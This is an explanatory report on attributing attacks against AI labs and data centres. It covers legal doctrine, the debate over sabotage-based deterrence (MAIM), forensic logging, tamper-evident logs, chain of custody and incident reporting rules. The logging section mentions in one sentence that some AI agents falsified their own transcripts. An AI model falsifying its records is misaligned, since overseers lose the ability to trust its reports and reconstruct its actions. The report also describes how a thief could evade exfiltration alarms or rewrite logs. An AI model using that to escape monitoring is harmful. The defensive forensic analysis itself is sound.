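A government that doesn't know who attacked it has one other legal argument, a plea of necessity. To use it, the government must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, have no other way to prevent that danger, and avoid seriously harming the essential interests of other states. For example, if stolen weights that could help people build a biological weapon were on a foreign server and about to go public, a government might argue that it can disable the server without knowing who rents it.

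AI agents raise further questions because it may be hard to connect the system that acted to the people who launched it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes separate findings on which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It cites the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, which warns that tracing an operation to a government's computers is "usually insufficient evidence" against that government. The paper also concludes that outsiders can't establish who commands Chinese cyber operations, because no public record sets out the chain of command. That would be a serious obstacle to trying a commander, but it matters less for blaming the state, because Article 4 makes a state responsible for what its army units do, whoever gave the order.

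### Why governments keep quiet

A government may be sure who was behind an attack and still choose not to accuse them publicly. In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets treat a public accusation as a political decision that involves trade-offs between the facts of the operation, the law, the position of allies and the wider relationship with the accused state. They argue that more public attribution isn't always better, and a government should have a consistent goal but weigh the risks of each case separately.

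In Tomas's case, publishing the call would warn the ministry that somebody was listening, and the government might then miss a later call that ordered another theft. If an allied service recorded the call, the ally would also expect a say in whether to publish it.

An ally that sells a lot to the accused country may refuse to join a public accusation, and its absence would be conspicuous. A government that says another state burned down a data centre will also face demands to respond. If it keeps the finding private, it can negotiate or quietly warn the other state. A government that steals files from its rivals may also not want to emphasise the rule it is accusing them of breaking.

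Governments also accuse without showing their evidence, as the United States did when it charged Russian officers over Olympic Destroyer. Such an accusation can still warn other possible victims, justify sanctions or let the attackers know they have been caught. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that states had no legal obligation to publish the information behind an attribution.

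That is hard to reconcile with the spirit of a 2015 UN report, in which experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that accusations against states should be substantiated and that an operation's origin in a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. A 2021 report by a later UN group advised states to consider an incident's technical features, scale and wider context, and to consult the other states involved. Neither report says how much evidence an accuser must show, or to whom. A government can therefore show its evidence to a few allies and claim to have substantiated the charge, while the accused state complains that it has seen none of it.

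### An independent attribution body

One proposal is for an international body outside any government's control to identify attackers. In 2017, Microsoft called for one, and RAND's *Stateless Attribution* proposed a consortium of technical experts with no government members. Such a body could examine evidence that people would distrust if it came from a rival state. It could also help countries without a large intelligence service, which now have to rely on an ally's account of who attacked them.

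The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons offers a partial precedent. In 2018 its members gave it the power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. But these investigators can analyse physical samples and work under a treaty that requires its members to cooperate, and no comparable treaty covers AI laboratories.

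Access to evidence would be the main difficulty. The investigators from METR and Redwood learned a great deal about the Hugging Face intrusion in six days because OpenAI showed them its transcripts. A state accused of theft has strong reasons to refuse such access, and the accuser's best evidence may be an intercepted call that it won't share with an international staff. A body without intelligence sources could often identify only the account or person involved, not the sponsor. If it reported that the sponsor was unknown, the accused state could cite that as if it were an acquittal.

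An attribution body therefore seems most useful for questions that outsiders can check, such as whether one model was derived from another's weights or whether somebody forged part of a malware file. Agreement on these questions would leave less to argue about, even if governments still disagreed about who gave the orders.

### Retaliation needs a culprit

Deterrence means discouraging an act by convincing whoever might commit it that they would suffer for it or fail. A state's threat of retaliation works only if a potential attacker expects to be identified if it attacks and left alone if it doesn't.

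Suppose a rival faces a 40% chance of retaliation if it attacks a data centre, and a 25% chance of mistaken retaliation if someone else does. If someone else will attack whenever the rival doesn't, holding back lowers the rival's risk of retaliation by only 15 percentage points. A victim that retaliates on weaker evidence will punish more guilty rivals but also more innocent ones, so its threat to retaliate may deter attacks no better than before.

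The harm a mistake would do can also make retaliation unattractive. If striking the wrong nuclear power would be 50 times worse than leaving an attack unanswered, the formula gives a threshold of 50/51, or about 98% certainty, and evidence about who sponsored an attack is seldom that strong.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence that relies on sabotage. They argue that if a rival were close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, a state that expected to be dominated would have a strong reason to disable the rival's project first. If every power knows this, they argue, none will dare to bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI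 Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They present it as a dynamic that may soon exist, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

The available methods range from covert tampering with a training run to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* arranges them as an escalation ladder, which is meant to give the rival a chance to back down before the attacks get worse.

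In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that nuclear deterrence depends on conditions that AI lacks. A state under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows who launched them, but an AI system could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and an autonomous swarm of agents might have no obvious operator to punish.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because a developer that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who destroyed it.

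A state that expects its AI project to be sabotaged every time will stop building, even if it never learns who is responsible. But if the prize is large, the threat of sabotage has to be very reliable. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 50 times the cost of the project. On expected value alone, it will continue as long as its chance of finishing is above one in fifty, so saboteurs would have to succeed at least 98% of the time to deter it.

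*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a US nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that sabotage can be so reliable. Developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, and even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them. The essay does allow that cautious leaders might give up even when the odds favour continuing, rather than gamble an enormous investment.

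Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope no attack comes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful without stopping the project, because it forces the rival to spend money on defence and may push it towards less dangerous methods.

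### Knowing when to strike

Even an anonymous saboteur has to identify which of the rival's projects is dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two ways to get this wrong. American officials might see China buying advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss an improvement in algorithms. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 reportedly surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

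This is dangerous because, under the threshold formula, a more frightened government needs less evidence to attack. If it thinks that missing a real bid for dominance would be nine times worse than sabotaging a harmless project, it should attack once it is more than 10% sure that the project is a real bid. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with an intensity close to paranoia.

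American nuclear early-warning systems also produced false alarms, including 1,152 moderately serious ones between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). A false alarm about missiles is over within the hour, when no missiles arrive, but one about a secret training run could last for months.

The proposed remedy is inspection, so that states don't have to rely on spies. States are supposed to gain the leverage to demand inspections by threatening sabotage. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish others for crossing a line it can't monitor, and it can't monitor the line until it has used that threat to win the right to inspect.

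Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems doing research on their successors without human help, which should be easier to see. They expect such a fleet to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also argue that poor visibility and the fear of sudden breakthroughs come from the race and would exist without MAIM. This last point is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a description of the world, but it doesn't make a decision to strike any better informed.

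### Blame for somebody else's attack

The escalation ladder also makes attribution harder to leave out. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use limited sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort" and show that they are willing to go further. Anonymous sabotage can still destroy a project, but it works poorly as a warning. A developer whose training run keeps failing may blame faulty chips. Even if its engineers find sabotage, they won't know which country is unhappy, or what the developer would have to stop doing to satisfy it.

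A private message from the saboteur could solve that problem. But anybody could then send a similar message after an attack they had nothing to do with, just as people have falsely claimed responsibility for arson.

The victim will also look for a culprit, whether or not the theory requires one, because it may want revenge or to prevent the next attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state that has publicly threatened to sabotage its rival is the obvious suspect for anything that goes wrong in the rival's data centres.

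Suppose a fire destroys a large training cluster, and the forensic evidence is five times as likely if the rival was responsible as if it wasn't. If investigators initially thought there was a 20% chance that the rival did it, they would now be 56% sure. If the rival's threats had raised their initial suspicion to 50%, the same evidence would make them 83% sure. A terrorist group, or a third country that would gain from a conflict between the two powers, could exploit that suspicion by planting fairly ordinary clues, without having to forge a perfect case.

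*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that advanced AI could help third parties spread deception on a large scale while leaders are already making decisions under pressure. But it also gives reasons to doubt that a race would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

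RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, and stressed that they needed to know quickly who was responsible. The scenario has seemed less remote since July 2026, when Hugging Face could see that AI agents had broken in but not whose they were.

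RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a game between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated. But in the simplest version, each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both do it. Because there are only two players, each knows who sabotaged it. Real governments have to work that out, and adding a third player who can attack while posing as another would probably make the outcome worse.

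The main alternative to MAIM is to make attacks less damaging. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive it. Mazarr would combine resilience with mutual promises not to attack and with better intelligence, including the ability to attribute attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja object that a rival could see heavily protected data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, and might attack before the work was finished. That risk is real if one side hides what it is doing behind the new defences, but backup copies and spare computing capacity at other sites pose little threat. A government that can restart its training runs elsewhere also has time to find out who attacked it before deciding whether to retaliate.

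## What evidence must be kept before an attack happens?

Waiting to retaliate doesn't help a government if the evidence disappears in the meantime. Most of the evidence that identifies an attacker has to be recorded before anyone suspects an attack, because logs can't be created afterwards. Google could trace Linwei Ding's uploads because its software had already logged them, and stored transcripts established who had broken into Hugging Face.

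### What to record

In Dana's laboratory, the log led to twenty people because they all shared one account. If each engineer had used a separate login and a physical security key, the same log would have pointed to one of them. An intruder could still have taken over that engineer's open session, but investigators would have known whose movements to check first.

Automated jobs are harder to tie to a person because servers load the weights every time they start, and the log lists only a service account. The log also needs to record which job the server was running and which employee launched it.

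| Record | Details to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of the weights | Person, machine, job, and the copy's watermark if it has one | Who opened the file |
| Outbound traffic | Destination and volume for each machine | Whether a copy left |
| Changes to training code and settings | Author, reviewer and reason | Who could have sabotaged a run |
| Checkpoints | Hash and digital signature | Whether anyone altered the weights |
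| Agents' actions | Original instructions, commands and the person who launched them | Whose agents they were |
| Doors and cameras | Badge numbers and footage | Who was in the building |

Traffic records have to cover long periods. A thief who sends out 1.5 terabytes at 10 megabits per second moves about 108 gigabytes a day, so an alarm set at 500 gigabytes a day would never go off. A monthly total would show the whole 1.5 terabytes going to one address, unless the thief used several.

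A record of the reason for each change is useful because developers still choose many training settings by trial and error. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can't reliably infer intent from such a choice. A saboteur can record a false reason, but investigators can then check it against what the change did.

A checkpoint needs a digital signature to protect it from an intruder who can replace both the file and its stored hash. The intruder can't forge the signature without the secret key, so that key has to be kept somewhere the intruder can't reach. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

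An agent's own transcript isn't enough evidence, because the agent can falsify it, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Software outside the agent's control has to record each command as it runs.

The systems that keep these records need synchronised clocks. If the door's clock in Dana's laboratory was forty minutes slow, the log would show her arriving half an hour before the copying began when she actually arrived ten minutes after. A developer that rents space in a shared data centre also needs a contract that lets it see the door records and footage, since these belong to the landlord.

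### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A log is tamper-evident if each entry carries a code computed from that entry and the code before it. Real systems use a hash, but a toy version with three-digit codes works the same way. Each code is the last three digits of the sum of the entry's time, written as a number, and 7 times the previous code. The first entry uses 100 as the previous code.

| Entry | Calculation | Code |
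|---|---|---|
| 02:38, account logs in | 7 × 100 + 238 = 938 | 938 |
| 02:40, account copies the weights | 7 × 938 + 240 = 6,806 | 806 |
| 02:55, account logs out | 7 × 806 + 255 = 5,897 | 897 |

Suppose the thief deletes the second entry. The last entry's code should now be 821, because 7 × 938 + 255 = 6,821, but the log still has 897. A forger could easily find a false entry that gives the right code under this toy rule, but that is practically impossible with a proper hash, which covers the entry's full text.

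Chaining doesn't stop a thief who can rewrite the whole log. An administrator could delete the second entry, change the last code to 821 and leave a log that looks intact. The system therefore has to send the latest code regularly to a place the administrators can't change, such as a machine run by another company. If that machine received 897 at 02:56, a log that ends in 821 is false. In 1995 a US company called Surety began printing codes of this kind in the *New York Times* every week, so a forger would have had to alter the printed copies too.

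The outside code shows that somebody changed the log, but not what the missing entry contained. To recover the entry, the company needs a second copy of the log, also kept where administrators can't reach it. If the company sends the code out only once an hour, a thief has up to an hour to rewrite the log before the next code is sent. An administrator can also switch the log off, so it helps if the log records an entry every minute even when nothing happens, because any interruption then leaves a visible gap.

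### What disappears first

Evidence can last anywhere from less than a second to years. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds by how quickly they disappear. The contents of GPU memory disappear first, because the chip may overwrite them while it is still answering the same request. The full text given to the model is usually lost when the request ends, unless somebody logged it. Network traffic and the server's ordinary memory come next. Logs, searchable document stores and agents' saved records last longer, and the weights and training data last longest.

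Responders should first collect whatever accessible evidence will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering GPU memory with today's tools "largely aspirational", so the developer has to set up any recording before an attack. Longer-lasting evidence often explains the most, but the developer usually holds it, and the first victim may be someone else who can't access it.

Rebuilding a suspect machine right away destroys much of the evidence left on it. Its logs survive only if the machine had already sent them elsewhere.

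Setting failed servers aside for a day before rebuilding them would leave little of a large cluster idle. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had about 2,000 servers and 7.8 unexpected failures a day. If each failure involved one server, setting those servers aside for 24 hours would have idled about 0.4% of the cluster. Examining eight servers a day would take far more staff time than it is worth, but an operator could automatically copy each server's memory and disk before the rebuild and look at the copies only if something else seemed wrong.

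### Chain of custody

Suppose police find the laboratory's weights on a drive in Dana's flat. Her lawyer will ask how anyone knows the police didn't put them there. The police can answer with the chain of custody, the documented record of who has held the drive and whether anybody altered it. For example, one officer signs that she sealed the drive in a bag at 07:20, and an analyst signs that he opened the bag at 11:05, copied the drive and recorded the copy's hash.

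If a drive sits in an unlocked office over a weekend and an analyst hashes it on Monday, the hash can show only that the data hasn't changed since Monday. That doesn't mean anyone tampered with the drive, but it lets the defence argue that someone could have added or changed a file over the weekend.

An AI system is harder to preserve than a drive. A company's assistant may search a store of documents that staff edit every day, so a copy of the store shows only what it held when the copy was made. The model may also answer the same question differently the next time. Worse, a provider can update a hosted model without telling anyone, so an investigator may examine a different model from the one that did the damage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each observed behaviour to the model version and settings behind it. They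 treat it as a capability the field still lacks.

### Full, partial and outside-only access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model, published in August 2026, sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. In their invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction.

| Investigator | Access | What the investigator can conclude | Confidence |
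|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Full: weights and training data | Somebody's poisoned training examples caused the steering | High |
| The financial firm | Partial: logs, prompts and agent records | A corrupted document alone doesn't explain it, and the recorded policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator | Outside only: the assistant's answers | The assistant behaved harmfully, for unknown reasons | Low |

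This is a useful guide to what each party can claim, but the confidence levels describe how much an investigator can see, not how trustworthy the investigator is. In this case the developer sees the most and also has the most to lose from the findings, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Even the developer's finding doesn't identify the attacker, because showing who added the poisoned examples requires an access log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a "first scaffold, not a validated standard", and say it still needs evaluation on real investigations.

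In November, Staeves and colleagues published a life-cycle model that lists the traces an AI system leaves at each of seven stages, from planning to everyday use. They also examined whether existing methods can answer an investigator's questions from those traces. These methods can answer some questions, such as whether somebody replaced a model during deployment or when it first behaved oddly, but investigators need new methods to find out what a changed training setting did to a model.

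Establishing whether a model is stolen also depends on evidence kept before the attack, according to Staeves and colleagues. This seems to undervalue tests that compare two sets of weights, which work well in experiments but aren't yet an established forensic method. Staeves and colleagues advise starting with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and often examining the model itself last.

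Staeves and colleagues tried their catalogue on a real case, the US investigation of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The catalogue had a place for all 30 kinds of AI-related record mentioned in the official file, most of them company policies and procedures. They chose the case because it covered several stages, but the crash involved no attacker. The test is therefore good evidence that the catalogue can organise a case file, but it provides hardly any evidence that the catalogue would help investigators identify a thief.

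### Who has to be told

The main US rule on reporting attacks isn't in force yet. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require companies in critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

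The CIRCIA rule would probably cover large AI data centres. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says it would apply to companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology. But industry and Congress complained that the 2024 draft was too broad, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says it isn't clear how CISA will redefine which companies are covered. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the think tank IAPS says it wants the government to make sure that AI data centres are included.

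The draft would also cover some insider thefts. Its examples include unauthorised downloading to a flash drive, according to Morrison Foerster's *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*. It is less clear whether the draft would cover a fire under a power cable, because the definition concerns information systems.

Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years. This would stop a victim from deleting evidence after reporting an attack, but it would not preserve logs that the victim overwrote before noticing the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* cites an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over 11 years. Even if the roughly 316,000 organisations covered bore all of it, each would pay about $750 a year on average, which looks modest.

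Other duties already apply, but many would miss a theft of weights.

| Rule | Deadline | Would it cover stolen weights? |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rules, for listed companies | Four business days | Only if the theft matters to investors |
| US state breach notification laws | Varies | Seldom, because most protect personal data |
| California's frontier AI law | 15 days | Only if the theft leads to death or injury |
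| The EU's NIS2 directive, for cloud and data centre companies | 24 hours for a first warning | If the loss or disruption is severe |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Five days | Yes, for companies that signed it |

NIS2 requires a company to state in its first warning whether it suspects a malicious act. A data centre operator in the EU therefore has a day to decide whether it suspects that a failure was an attack, though it can correct that view later.

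The EU's AI Act will add duties to keep logs and report serious incidents for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 and August 2028. They should help investigators reconstruct what a system did, but they weren't designed to show who copied its weights.

Reports help with attribution only if somebody compares them. An odd connection from a rented server may look like noise to one laboratory, but if three laboratories see the same server trying the same stolen password, they are probably looking at one campaign. According to MeriTalk, CISA's new voluntary reporting form, released in November, collects details of attackers' methods in standard terms so that staff can spot such links.

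*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a dedicated sharing centre for AI companies, like those that banks and energy companies already have. Members would report near misses as well as successful attacks, and governments would pass on threat intelligence. The experts consulted for the paper ranked information sharing second in importance among the priorities for AI security. Competitors may hesitate to join because of antitrust law and liability, so the paper suggests legal protection for sharing in good faith.

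Such a centre would also depend on its government contacts remaining available. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) quotes the head of the information technology sector's sharing centre as saying that CISA went largely silent during a partial government shutdown in spring 2026. The sharing centre's members that run data centres kept in touch with an FBI field office instead.

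### What the records cost

Video costs far more to store than text. Suppose a company writes ten million log entries a day at 500 bytes each and runs 500 cameras at two megabits per second. A year of logs takes up about 1.8 terabytes, and a year of footage about 3,900. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing that year of logs costs about $37 a month, and storing the footage costs about $79,000 a month. The company can therefore keep its access logs for many years, which is useful because intruders may go unnoticed that long. It will probably overwrite most footage after a few weeks, unless an alarm identifies which hours to save.

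Vetting and monitoring also intrude on employees' privacy. Gekker and colleagues suggest that AI companies borrow from government security clearances, which cover people's finances, foreign contacts, mental health treatment and social media. They also want regular re-checks, but warn that overly strict rules could put off talented staff. In Europe, the law limits how companies can monitor employees. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the employer hadn't told him in advance how far the monitoring would go.

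Broad monitoring also produces many false suspicions. If one of 3,000 employees is a thief and software flags 1% of the innocent ones, it will flag about 30 innocent people and at most one thief. Recording who accesses the weights is less intrusive than recording everything an employee does, and probably more useful. Google's case against Ding began with uploads and door records.

The records are also worth stealing. An attacker could use a log of who can open the weights to choose whom to bribe or trick. Agents' transcripts may contain passwords, customers' data and the written-out reasoning that rivals want for distillation. The monitoring software is also a target, because it often has access to every machine. In 2020 attackers hid malware in an update to SolarWinds' network-monitoring product, and thousands of organisations installed it.

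Encrypting the log and keeping passwords out of it both reduce these risks. The surest protection is to delete entries nobody needs any more. A chained log can allow this if each code is computed from the entry's hash instead of its text, because the company can then erase an old entry, keep its hash and still check the rest of the chain.
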